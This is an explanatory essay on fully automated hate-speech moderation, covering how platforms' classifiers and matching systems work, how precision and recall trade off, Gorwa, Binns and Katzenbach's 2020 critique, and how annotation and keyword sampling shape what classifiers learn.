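# The Limits of Fully Automated Hate-Speech Moderation and the Removal of Legitimate Speech

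## How platforms moderate speech by machine

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts may stay on an online platform, who can see them and whether they earn money. Large platforms now use software for much of this work. Hate speech, which attacks or threatens people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender, is hard for software to identify because so much depends on who is speaking and why. The software leaves a good deal of hate speech online and also removes posts that break no rule, including complaints by the people under attack. Both errors matter most where moderation is fully automated, meaning that the platform acts on a flagged post before any person has looked at it.

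The usual definition of algorithmic moderation comes from *Algorithmic content moderation*, a primer on the technology by Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach (2020). It covers systems that match or classify users' posts, leading to a decision such as a removal or an account takedown. Gorwa and his colleagues argued that even well-tuned systems could make moderation more opaque, less fair and less openly political.

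Platforms turned to software because of volume. YouTube reported in 2025 that users upload over 20 million videos a day, and that in 2024 they wrote over 100 million comments a day. Facebook and Instagram together carry hundreds of billions of new pieces of content a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta has over 15,000 human reviewers, according to its undated page *Detecting violations*. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only 200 billion, each reviewer would have to review nearly 150,000 items a day to check everything, or more than one a second around the clock. Most of those items need no review, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of the total, but the company still has to find the items that break its rules.

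### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a Belgian woman living abroad writes, "My landlord told me Belgians are cockroaches. I'm still shaking." She is repeating the insult to report it. Whether her post stays up depends on a series of steps, most of which can happen with or without a person involved.

People write the rule, which at Meta is the *Hateful Conduct* policy. It bans direct attacks on people over characteristics that include race, national origin, religion, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity. The more severe of its two tiers includes comparisons to insects and lists cockroaches as an example. The policy also allows users to share someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them, but Meta may remove the post if that intention is unclear. So the woman has not broken the rule if the reviewer or the software can tell what she is doing.

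Next, the platform has to detect the post. Facebook at first relied on users to report posts, and its staff then reviewed each one, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Software now scans posts without waiting for a report. Some of this software is crude. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, X (formerly Twitter) uses heuristics (keywords or patterns of behaviour typical of a violation) to react quickly to new kinds of abuse. Platforms also choose what to scan for. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company now concentrates its scanning on illegal and severe violations and relies more on user reports for the rest.

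A classifier that scans the woman's post produces a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a stronger prediction of hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that makes the prediction and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. The simplest such system uses two thresholds. A platform might remove everything above 0.95, send everything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. (These figures are invented; Gorwa and colleagues found the companies reluctant to explain how their systems work.) With those settings, a reviewer would read the woman's post. If the platform lowered the removal threshold to 0.90, the system would delete the post before a reviewer saw it.

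Platforms let software act without human review when they trust its accuracy. X uses a model's past accuracy to decide whether its flags lead to automatic action or human review, and staff individually check a sample of its flags before launch. Facebook officials wrote in 2018 that they automatically removed posts supporting terrorism only when the tool's confidence was high enough to make it more accurate than human reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues call this a strange assertion because one would expect accuracy to be measured against those reviewers' decisions.

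Removal is the harshest action short of closing an account, and milder ones leave the post online. Meta's *Taking action* lists three responses, "remove, reduce and inform", and the company often reduces the distribution of posts that do not quite meet its standard for removal. X's *California Terms of Service Report* describes a label that can keep a post out of search results, trends and recommendations. YouTube can withdraw advertising from a video. Milder actions do less damage when the software is wrong, but a user whose post reaches hardly anyone still loses an audience, and may find that harder to notice than a removal.

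When people review posts, they work through queues. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) explains that posts the technology is unsure about go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, and that Meta sometimes gives them background on a slur that members of the targeted group also use about themselves. Software often sets the order of the queue too. Using scores to decide which posts people review first, while leaving the decision to them, is called triage.

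The last step is an appeal, which the user has to file. If the woman does not appeal, her post will probably stay down. According to the European Commission, users in the European Union have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal channels under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main platform law. Platforms reversed 30% of those decisions.

TikTok removes most videos automatically, with no person involved beforehand. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives the company's figures for the last quarter of 2025, when automated systems took down about 153 million of the 175 million videos removed worldwide, or 87%. A 2026 copy of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must submit their moderation decisions, shows 3.8 billion decisions across platforms in six months, 43% of them fully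 automated.

That 43% is a poor guide to social media. Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a re-aggregation of the same records, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the volume, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month. The records are also unreliable on how much moderation is fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research showing that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but entered no fully automated actions in the database. None of these totals separates hate speech from other content.

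### Matching and classification

Software detects banned content in two main ways. The first, matching, checks whether an upload is the same as an item already on a list. The software reduces each banned image or video to a short string called a hash and compares the hash of every new upload with the stored ones. Platforms generally use perceptual hashes, which record features a viewer would notice, such as shapes and corners, so that a cropped or rotated copy still has a hash close to the original's. Cryptographic hashes are unsuitable because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different string.

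The best-known test of matching came in March 2019, when a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook fingerprinted about 800 versions of the video. Gorwa and colleagues report that, by Facebook's count, users tried to upload the video at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and the software blocked around 1.2 million of those attempts. It did not stop the other 300,000 or so at upload. The episode also showed how far the human role had shrunk since 2016, when Facebook insisted that matches against the industry's shared database of terrorist content would go to further review and not be blocked automatically.

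Platforms use classification for material that has no earlier copy. No database holds a fingerprint of the Belgian woman's two sentences, because nobody has written them before. A fingerprint of the landlord's insult would not help much either, since the next person can write "Belgian vermin" or many other variants. A classifier is a model that has learned statistical patterns from many posts labelled by hand, and it estimates which label a new post would get. It can give "Belgian vermin" a high score even if that phrase never appeared in its examples. But the score is only an estimate, and it may be wrong for the woman's post, which contains the landlord's insult word for word.

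Matching software also struggles with context. Meta gives the example of an image of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Loose matching removes the accurate image along with the false one, and strict matching misses the screenshot. Detecting hate speech in new text is harder because the software has no known item to look for and must estimate how the words are being used.

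### Hate speech, offensive language and illegal speech

Three invented posts show the categories that classifiers, and people, tend to run together:

- "Belgians are cockroaches." This is hate speech, because it attacks people for their national origin.
- "You absolute idiot, you park like a drunk toddler." This is offensive language. It insults someone, but not for any protected characteristic, and so falls outside a hate-speech rule (a rule on harassment might still apply).
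- "Saturday at nine, outside the Belgian school. Bring petrol." This is incitement to violence, which is illegal in most countries whatever the platform's rules are.

The first post may be illegal, depending on where its author and readers live. Platform rules usually reach further than the law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression research group, found that Facebook's first hate-speech rule set a much lower threshold, covering "singling out" people on the basis of nine characteristics. A year later Facebook narrowed the wording to "attacks".

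The wording of Meta's policy has kept changing. Its list of banned expressions once included "I hate" and "I despise" when aimed at a protected group, but the current list omits both. A classifier trained on labels from the older rule would now flag posts that Meta permits.

Sometimes a country's law is stricter than a platform's own rules. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted over 27 million items that broke a country's law but not its own rules, including through automated blocks in Indonesia. At X, moderators check a reported post against the company's rules first and consider local law only if the post passes. However, the European Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions.

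### Counting the two errors

Over-removal means taking down posts that break no rule. Statisticians call these false positives. Under-removal means leaving up posts that do break a rule, or false negatives. Take 100 posts, of which 10 are hate speech, and a system that removes whatever it flags:

| | Flagged and removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8 | 2 (under-removal) | 10 |
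| Not hate speech | 4 (over-removal) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech, which in the table is 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all hate speech that the system flags, which is 8 of 10, or 80%. A system can have high precision with low recall. If it flagged only one post, correctly, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. Overall accuracy is a worse measure than either, because the system in the table gets 94 of 100 posts right, while a system that removed nothing would get 90.

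A company's reported error rate depends heavily on whether it divides its mistakes by enforcement actions or by all content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook hit something that broke no rule. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta also reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are compatible because nearly all content is harmless and never targeted for removal. If there were 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals, although that is an upper limit and the true number may be much lower.

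Meta's precision figures combine most of its rules and include decisions by both people and software, so the precision of its automated hate-speech removals could be higher or lower. Precision also doesn't measure how much hate speech stays up.

### From keyword lists to language models

Automated moderation is older than social media. Users of Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, tried out automatic filters against spam, and in 1993 someone accidentally released one on the network. Early filters for abusive language relied on lists of banned words. Gorwa and colleagues note that users worked out which words were banned and changed the spelling, while a simple search for "ass" also caught "association". In the 1990s researchers added hand-written patterns, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun. Machine learning then replaced many of the hand-written patterns with ones learned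 from labelled examples. Simple "bag of words" models ignored word order, so they could not tell who was insulting whom. Later models represented each word by the words that tend to appear near it.

The large platforms adopted these tools quickly once political pressure rose. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, announced Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. After a controversy over hate speech in Myanmar, Facebook improved its Burmese-language classifiers, and takedowns from automated flags rose 39% in six months.

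The 2020 pandemic suddenly cut the human moderation workforce just as social media use jumped, and platforms relied more on automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued at the time that this should be temporary. Six years later, York and McSherry (2026) wrote for the same group, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it had not been. They do grant automation one clear benefit, that it can spare moderators some of the horrific material they would otherwise have to review.

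The newest tools are large language models, general-purpose systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and can take a written policy as an instruction. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes a system that combines these with older machine-learning models and heuristics. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a phased move towards "AI-first enforcement", with people still making the most complex and high-impact decisions.

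## What Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach argued in 2020

In February 2020, six years before Meta announced its move towards AI-first enforcement, Gorwa and colleagues asked in the journal *Big Data & Society* what would be wrong with automated moderation even if it worked well. Their paper opens with the Christchurch attack. Within hours, software was comparing every image and video uploaded to Facebook with a shared database that now held fingerprints of the gunman's video. They call this an "incredible technical and computational feat" and conclude that large platforms can no longer meet public expectations without automation. But they were concerned about its side effects, most of which do not go away when the software gets more accurate.

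By 2020, governments had begun to set deadlines for removing illegal posts that were so short only software could meet them. Companies were also presenting AI as the answer to their political troubles. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, mentioned it dozens of times in his 2018 testimony to the US Congress. Gorwa and colleagues thought much of this was self-serving but not all hype, since the companies' own figures showed that software already did a large share of the moderation.

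Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach had no access to the systems they studied, so they worked from press releases, white papers, technical reports and investigative journalism. They warn that they probably missed some systems. They measured no error rates, so their conclusions depend on their reasoning and the cases they collected.

### Two questions about any moderation system

The paper sorts systems by how the software identifies a post (matching or prediction) and by what happens next. "Hard" moderation blocks or removes the post, while "soft" moderation flags it or makes it less visible. Gorwa and colleagues give an example of each combination:

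| | Matching | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | PhotoDNA | Perspective |
| Soft | Content ID | Twitter's Quality Filter |

PhotoDNA is Microsoft's tool for finding known images of child abuse. Content ID is YouTube's copyright system, and it presumably counts as soft because a copyright holder can leave a matching video up and collect a share of the advertising revenue. The Quality Filter was meant to predict which tweets were spam or otherwise low in quality, and it muted notifications about them without deleting the tweets.

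Perspective doesn't fit neatly into its box in the table. Jigsaw offered its toxicity scores as feedback for people writing comments or as help for moderators, and each site decides whether a high score means deletion. Gorwa and colleagues acknowledge that many systems can run in either mode, so the table classifies uses of software rather than the software itself. That is probably more helpful for hate speech, because the same classifier, with the same errors, can delete a post or just move it up a reviewer's queue.

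Their definition of moderation also leaves out a lot, including recommendation algorithms, community norms and site design. Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, criticizes much research for treating moderation as a series of decisions and judging the algorithms by their accuracy. Gorwa and colleagues do define moderation by its decisions, but they don't judge the algorithms mainly by accuracy.

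### Copyright, terrorism and toxic speech

Each of the paper's three cases is harder for software than the last, because the software has less to check a post against. Copyright came first, largely because powerful companies had money at stake. Google bought YouTube in 2006, and the media company Viacom soon sued over the films and programmes that users were uploading. YouTube built Content ID under that pressure. Copyright holders supply their works, and Content ID looks for copies, including recordings of live performances of a supplied song.

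Content ID can match a song correctly and still flag a lawful use. Copyright law allows some copying, such as for parody or teaching, but a song's fingerprint holds no information about why someone used it. Gorwa and colleagues cite several studies that reported substantial over-removal on video platforms. They add that a user with a clear case may need months and legal help to win it.

For terrorism, the software checks uploads against the shared database, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up. Thirteen companies were using it by the time of the paper. Each applies its own definition of terrorist content. Gorwa and colleagues could not find out whether a company's staff review fingerprints added by other companies before using them to block posts. Facebook also used a classifier to look for new material supporting ISIS and al-Qaeda. It removed 1.9 million pieces of such content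 in the first quarter of 2018 and more than 7 million in the second.

The purpose of a post also matters, because a recruiter and a witness may post the same footage and only the witness has a good claim to keep it up. YouTube's systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war. Gorwa and colleagues found no public information on what rate of such mistakes the companies considered acceptable.

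Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach include hate speech in the category of toxic speech, where the software usually has no original to compare a post with. Perspective's first model was trained on comments Wikipedia editors made while arguing about articles. Paid online workers had labelled these comments for personal attacks and harassment. The model scored well in its developers' tests, but after Google's subsidiary opened it to the public, users found that it rated the word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" 3% toxic.

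Those two scores show that a model can do well on its test data and still rate the bare name of an ethnic group as far more toxic than praise for Hitler. They don't measure how often Perspective went wrong, because critics picked them out for being bad, and Perspective has had many updates since.

### Making decisions harder to inspect

Gorwa and colleagues drew three arguments from these cases. First, they feared that automation would undo much of the recent progress in opening up moderation, which had long been secretive. Outside pressure had brought modest changes, with Facebook publishing its rules, creating an appeals process and starting work on an independent oversight body. When software flags a post, outsiders do not know what criteria it used, and a company can cite commercial secrecy to avoid explaining. Users get little indication of whether a machine was involved in a removal.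 Even trusted auditors and researchers could not look inside the databases of banned content.

Most of these are facts about companies, and a company could change them while keeping its software. A contractor in an outsourced review office is also hard to inspect. Software is easier to inspect in one respect, because an outsider with access can change one word in a post and see how the score changes. People found the "Arabs" result this way. The paper's most precise account of failings is of an automated system, and critics could document those failings because Jigsaw had let anyone use it.

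Platforms have mostly not followed Jigsaw's example, and for hate speech the worry has held up well. In *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024), Dergacheva and Katzenbach, who was the third author of the 2020 paper, examined the EU's database of moderation decisions. They found it very informative about copyright, where YouTube alone had submitted over 946,000 decisions, but "rather useless" for researchers of hate speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) observes that platforms have yet to fully implement many of the safeguards that researchers and campaigners asked for. According to *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a study from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the newest tools have not improved matters much, and platforms have been adopting language models for moderation largely without scrutiny.

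Some opacity would also remain after disclosure. Two classifiers can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular post, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. According to *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), this makes it difficult to enforce a consistent policy. Suppose a platform trained two such models and only one would remove the Belgian woman's post about her landlord. If the platform used that one, her post would be removed because of the choice of model, a reason she could not find in the hate-speech policy.

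### Unequal treatment by an accurate classifier

Gorwa and colleagues' argument about justice starts from the familiar problem that a classifier may make more mistakes with one group's way of speaking than with another's, and so remove more of that group's harmless posts. Better training data might fix that, but they also claim that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally. They reason that it needs a definition of offence, and that any definition ranks some kinds of offence above others. The software will then block or allow a disproportionate share of what certain groups write, or of what other people write about them.

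Their best example is a rule that Facebook's human moderators applied. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal guidelines that were meant to treat all races alike. The guidelines protected a sub-group only if every trait defining it was on the protected list. White men were protected because race and gender were both on the list, but Black children were left out because age was missing.

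A flawless classifier applying that rule would remove every attack on white men and leave up every attack on black children. Its precision and recall would both be 100%, because they measure how well the software's output matches the rule, not whether the rule is any good. This seems to me the paper's strongest point, and no later improvement in the technology affects it.

Their word "inevitably" is a little too strong. If members of one group post more hate speech, a perfect classifier will remove more of their posts, and few people would call that unjust. A definition could also happen to affect everyone equally. In practice, though, the people who write the definition have their own blind spots, and Gorwa and colleagues trace Facebook's rule to the social position of the staff who wrote it.

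A harder objection is that perfectly consistent human reviewers would have enforced the same rule with the same result. Gorwa and colleagues answer that automation can entrench an unjust rule in a "rapid, global, and inscrutable fashion". That point is fair but limited, because thousands of reviewers with one rulebook can also enforce it fairly quickly and globally. Software probably makes more difference by removing discretion, since a classifier will not bend the rule or complain to a manager, as a reviewer might after seeing a vicious attack on black children.

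They also doubt that statistical fairness tests can solve the problem, even though Binns had helped apply such tests to moderation in 2017. A company could equalise its error rates across every racial group and still leave black children unprotected, because leaving up attacks on them was not an error under the rule.

Later research complicates the idea of a perfectly accurate classifier. Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, describe how ambiguous the labelling of hateful posts is. Where people disagree about the right label, there is no agreed answer for the software to match. Models also disagree with each other, and *Algorithmic Arbitrariness* found that this disagreement can depend on the subject of a post and correlate with socio-demographic factors. As a result, how a post is classified may depend more on the platform's choice of model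 for some groups than for others.

### Rules that stop looking political

The third argument is a forecast, and Gorwa and colleagues put much of it as a question. Journalists, researchers and campaigners had made moderation a public issue, and governments and users were demanding a say in the rules. Gorwa and colleagues ask whether that attention will fade once software quietly removes unpleasant speech, and they compare this with spam filtering. Deciding whether an email is unwanted depends on context and is not trivial, but the filters now work so well that hardly anyone thinks about the question.

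They add that automation looks scientific and impartial compared with fallible human moderators, which suits companies that want to avoid disputes over their decisions. Facebook could boast of removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda proactively, but its figures covered only ISIS and al-Qaeda. Whether a Kurdish or Kashmiri separatist group counts as terrorist is a political question, and readers can't tell from the percentage that anyone had to decide it.

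So far the public has not lost interest. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict, describes social media as increasingly politicised. Gorwa later wrote a book about how governments in Europe, the United States, New Zealand and Australia regulate platforms, which he discussed with Hendrix (2024) in *Robert Gorwa Tackles the Politics of Platform Regulation*. The comparison with spam was always weak, because most people are glad to lose their spam and can usually retrieve a wrongly filtered message from a folder, whereas someone whose political post disappears has reason to complain and often has an audience.

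A narrower version of the forecast holds up better. People argue loudly about the wording of rules and about famous removals, and much less about the settings that determine how the rules work. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek reports in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that Facebook took nearly a year to write its ban on white nationalism, largely because staff were working out what other speech it might cover. Platforms test such changes on random samples of posts and count the false positives. Employees decided how many other people's posts Facebook would remove by mistake in order to catch white nationalists, while outsiders debated whether white nationalists were dangerous.

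### An "outsized" concern about over-removal

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach are less concerned with wrongful removal than with who writes the rules and who can hold the writers to account, which a more accurate system would not settle. They accept that classifiers do poorly with concepts as slippery as hate speech, and that automated systems probably make "hundreds, if not thousands" of incorrect decisions a day. But they call concern about these errors "outsized". They argue that matching systems make fewer of them because people have already checked the items these systems match against.

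Their estimate of daily errors looks low. Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, excluding spam and fake accounts, or about 1.1 million a day by Douek's figures. If its precision had been the 91% that Meta reported for 2026, around 100,000 of those actions each day would have been mistakes. Human reviewers would have made some of them, but even a 1% error rate would have meant 11,000 mistakes a day.

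Their point about matching has held up better, although their own copyright case seemed to count against it. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took YouTube's first figures on copyright enforcement as proof that "overblocking is real". Five years after the EU adopted its copyright directive, he wrote in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17* that overblocking was "not a very widespread problem", relying mostly on YouTube's own reports. Katzenbach evidently still thought the matter worth measuring, since Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock?*, compared Germany and France to look for over-removal on YouTube. None of this is very reassuring about hate speech, where platforms rely on classifiers for anything new.

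Researchers who measure classifiers' accuracy have cited the 2020 paper in support. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested publicly available models on a random sample of a day's tweets and found them so inaccurate that they advised against using them for fully automated moderation. They wrote that this reinforced concerns in "earlier theoretical work", meaning Gorwa and colleagues. The citation is fair, because the 2020 paper is theoretical and does raise the concern. But all the evidence about error rates comes from *HATEDAY*, and it covers only public models. Platforms' private models may do better.

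Their results are less directly relevant to the three arguments. How accurate a classifier is does not determine whether the rule it applies is just. According to the forecast about politics, the problem would even get worse as the software improves, because people notice a system less when it rarely fails.

### Scale and prior restraint

Two other papers in the same journal that year gave different reasons for questioning automation. Tarleton Gillespie's was about scale. Platforms say they need AI because no number of people could review everything, and Gillespie quotes Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, saying so. According to Douek, Gillespie thought companies were overstating the success of their automated systems, and he made a careful case for asking whether platforms need to be so large. He had argued in an earlier essay for the magazine Logic that platforms of this size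 differ in kind from smaller ones, and that operating at this scale means asking society to tolerate some terrible material staying online.

Douek doubts that smaller platforms would help much, because people would post just as much in total and someone would still have to moderate it. This argument holds for the number of errors, but it does not fully answer Gillespie. A mistaken rule on a platform with a million users affects only those users, who may be able to go elsewhere, and the moderators of a small forum are more likely to know that a regular member is quoting an insult she received.

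In *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, Emma Llansó objects that filtering is a form of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of penalising it afterwards. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, puts upload filters in this category because they screen posts before anyone can see them. The objection applies even to a filter that never makes a mistake, because people would still need a machine's approval before they could speak. Wrongful blocking at upload is also hard for others to notice, because the author may be the only person who knows the post existed.

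How far this objection applies to hate speech depends on who requires the filter and whether it acts before or after a post goes live. The legal tradition behind the objection developed to restrain governments, and Douek points out that it offers little guidance on private companies, which have speech rights of their own. The objection is therefore strongest where a law requires a platform to filter. It is weaker where software removes a post after it goes live, although the difference is hard to see if the post was up for only two seconds.

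### Choosing which errors to accept

Douek's answer to error is to plan for it. She opens with Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks, announced in March 2020. Within weeks its software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements still got through. Facebook similarly removed the accounts of anti-racist skinheads while trying to remove white supremacists. Douek thinks some such errors will always happen at this volume, whereas critics treat them as failures that a more careful company would have avoided. She thinks the useful questions are how many errors to accept and of which kind.

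On the second question, American free-speech law firmly prefers letting harmful speech through to silencing protected speech. Douek argues that a platform run that way would quickly fill with spam and abuse. She proposes two other principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing a speaker's interest against other people's and choosing a response that fits the harm, such as a warning label where deletion would be excessive. Probability means accepting that any system will get some cases wrong and deliberately choosing which errors to accept. With a given level of technology, catching more hate speech usually means removing more legitimate posts.

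That choice was unusually visible early in the pandemic, when platforms sent their reviewers home. They could have moderated less and left more harmful material up, but they relied on software and warned users to expect more wrongful removals. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, faced a similar choice with a tool for detecting known images of child abuse. A strict setting would miss images, and a loose one would produce so many false alarms that they might overwhelm investigators. Cloudflare let each customer choose the setting. If there is no single right setting for material that almost everyone agrees should be removed, there is unlikely to be one for hate speech.

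Douek recognises that accepting error also gives companies an excuse. After Facebook failed to remove a militia's call to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, Zuckerberg called it an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all event reports that day. Outsiders need to know the error rates and how the system works to tell unavoidable error from negligence, but companies rarely publish either. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach want much the same disclosure as Douek.

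They differ more in emphasis than in substance, but the argument about justice does expose a gap in discussions of acceptable error rates. Choosing which errors to accept also means choosing who will bear them, and an average hides that choice. For example, a platform might remove 1,000 posts, 900 by a majority group and 100 by a minority, and be wrong about 50 of them. The overall error rate of 5% might seem tolerable, but if 27 of the mistakes affect the majority and 23 affect the minority, the rates are 3% for the majority and 23% for the minority.

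Douek thinks some error rates are unacceptable. She suggests that live video may be so hard to moderate, and violent broadcasts so harmful, that platforms should not offer it widely until the technology improves. The same reasoning could apply to automatic removal. If every threshold misses too much hate speech or removes too much legitimate speech, a platform can forgo automatic removal and still use the classifier for triage.

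## How a classifier learns what counts as hate

A threshold sorts posts by their scores, and those scores depend on labels that people gave to other posts, sometimes years earlier. The standard method for building a classifier loses information at every stage. A team turns the hate-speech rule into instructions, chooses some posts and asks several people (annotators) to label each one. The team settles disagreements by majority vote, then trains a model to reproduce the resulting labels.

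Suppose a friend asks under the Belgian woman's post about her landlord, "What did he say when you complained?" She replies, "Belgians are cockroaches, apparently." Anyone reading the thread can see that she is quoting him somewhat bitterly. The platform then picks her reply as a training example.

### From the rule to a score

Annotators need instructions that they can apply quickly to thousands of posts. When a rule is reduced to a set of cues, exceptions can get lost, such as Meta's for reporting someone else's hateful words. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) lists four principles that its annotators relied on. Demeaning or dehumanizing language is typically hateful. An explicit statement of hate is too, unless it is clearly ironic. Slurs and very uvcivil language often indicate hate, and merely accusing someone of being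 hateful does not count. These principles are sensible, but none covers a person repeating an insult aimed at her. If she writes that people of her nationality are "apparently" what a dehumanizing label calls them, an annotator would have to guess whether "apparently" makes the post ironic.

Annotators often see the reply on its own, without the friend's question, the earlier post or any sign that the writer is Belgian. If two of the three label it hate speech and the third suspects it is a quotation, the dataset records the majority label, a 1 for hate speech, and omits the third annotator's doubt.

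In training, a simple classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the total, t, into a score of 1/(1 + e^−t). A total of zero gives 0.5, and large positive totals give scores close to 1. In an invented example, every post starts at −3, and the model's current weights are +0.8 for "Belgians", +4.5 for "cockroaches", −0.3 for "apparently" and zero for "are". A post containing each of these words once has a total of 2.0 and a score of 0.88.

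Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the gap between the score and the label. Here the label is 1 and the gap is 0.12, so training raises the weights of these words slightly. If one more annotator had recognised the quotation, the label would have been 0 and the gap 0.88, and training would have lowered the same weights by about seven times as much.

Newer models have far more parameters and use word order, but they still learn by reducing the gap between their scores and the labels. One label among thousands hardly matters, but annotators who misread this reply will probably misread others like it, and the model will then learn to treat "cockroaches" next to a nationality as hate, whoever is speaking. Its score is best understood as an estimate of how similar annotators would have voted on the text alone.

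### Posts chosen by keyword

The platform probably didn't pick the woman's reply at random, because random samples contain so little hate. For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 30,000 random Nigerian tweets. Only about 0.16% were hateful, so roughly 90,000 labels produced about 48 hateful examples. Dataset builders therefore look for posts that are likely to be abusive, and "cockroaches" is an obvious word to search for. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), all datasets of offensive language use some such process.

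The same Nigerian project also used 89 hate-related keywords, along with the names of often-targeted groups, to select 1,607 tweets for training. About a third of these were hateful, but they weren't typical of hateful tweets. Only 7.5% of them contained none of the search keywords, compared with about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample. Models achieved 83–90% average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) on the kind of test set researchers normally use, but only 34% on the random sample. Part of that drop is due to how rare hate is among random tweets, but it is just as rare on the platform.

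Two papers from 2019 examined what classifiers had learned from such data, both using a popular dataset of about 16,000 tweets. The models are now old, but their mistakes are instructive. The dataset's creators had searched for terms likely to appear alongside abuse and had picked up many sexist remarks about women commentating on football. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found "commentator", "football" and "announcer" among the words most strongly associated with abuse. They trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were.

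The other paper, *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* by Arango, Pérez and Poblete, examined who had written the tweets. Two users had produced 65% of the hateful ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising those two people's habits. Two published systems had reported F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 90% on this dataset, partly because information from the test tweets had leaked into training. Correcting that error brought both scores below 80%, and on a different set of tweets they fell below 50%. When the researchers kept each user's tweets entirely in either the training or the test data, the scores were 44% and 35%.

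Arango and colleagues then tried to fix the dataset by capping each user at 250 tweets per category and adding hateful tweets from another collection. On outside data, the F1 score for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for one system and 62% for the other, with half as many training examples. This is good evidence that variety matters more than size. But the whole gain came from recall, while precision fell from 69% to 45% in one system and from 60% to 48% in the other, so more than half of the tweets flagged by the retrained classifiers were not hateful.

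Researchers still have to enrich their samples. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected YouTube comments for a dataset on sexism and used a language model to find likely examples. The model marked 17% of all the comments as sexist, compared with 42% of those the researchers sent to annotators. But they took more care than the earlier teams, choosing videos by topic instead of searching for slurs and keeping many comments that the model had labelled harmless.

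### Agreement beyond chance

Dataset builders usually report how often their annotators agreed, but a raw percentage can be misleading when one label is rare. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), pairs of annotators agreed on 97.2% of the Instagram messages they labelled for harassment, yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.112.

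Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. It equals (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The Instagram figures imply chance agreement of about 96.8%, which is high because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. If both annotators in a pair used the harassment label equally often, then out of 1,000 messages they both passed about 970, both flagged about 2 and disagreed on the other 28. They therefore agreed on only about 2 of the 30 messages that at least one of them flagged. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same kind of correction to larger groups of annotators.

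Disagreement also limits how well anyone can measure a classifier's accuracy, because the test labels usually come from a majority vote too. Suppose two thirds of all suitable annotators would call the woman's reply hate speech. A new panel of three would still reach the opposite verdict about 26% of the time. On posts like hers, a classifier that always agreed with the wider majority would therefore score only about 74%.

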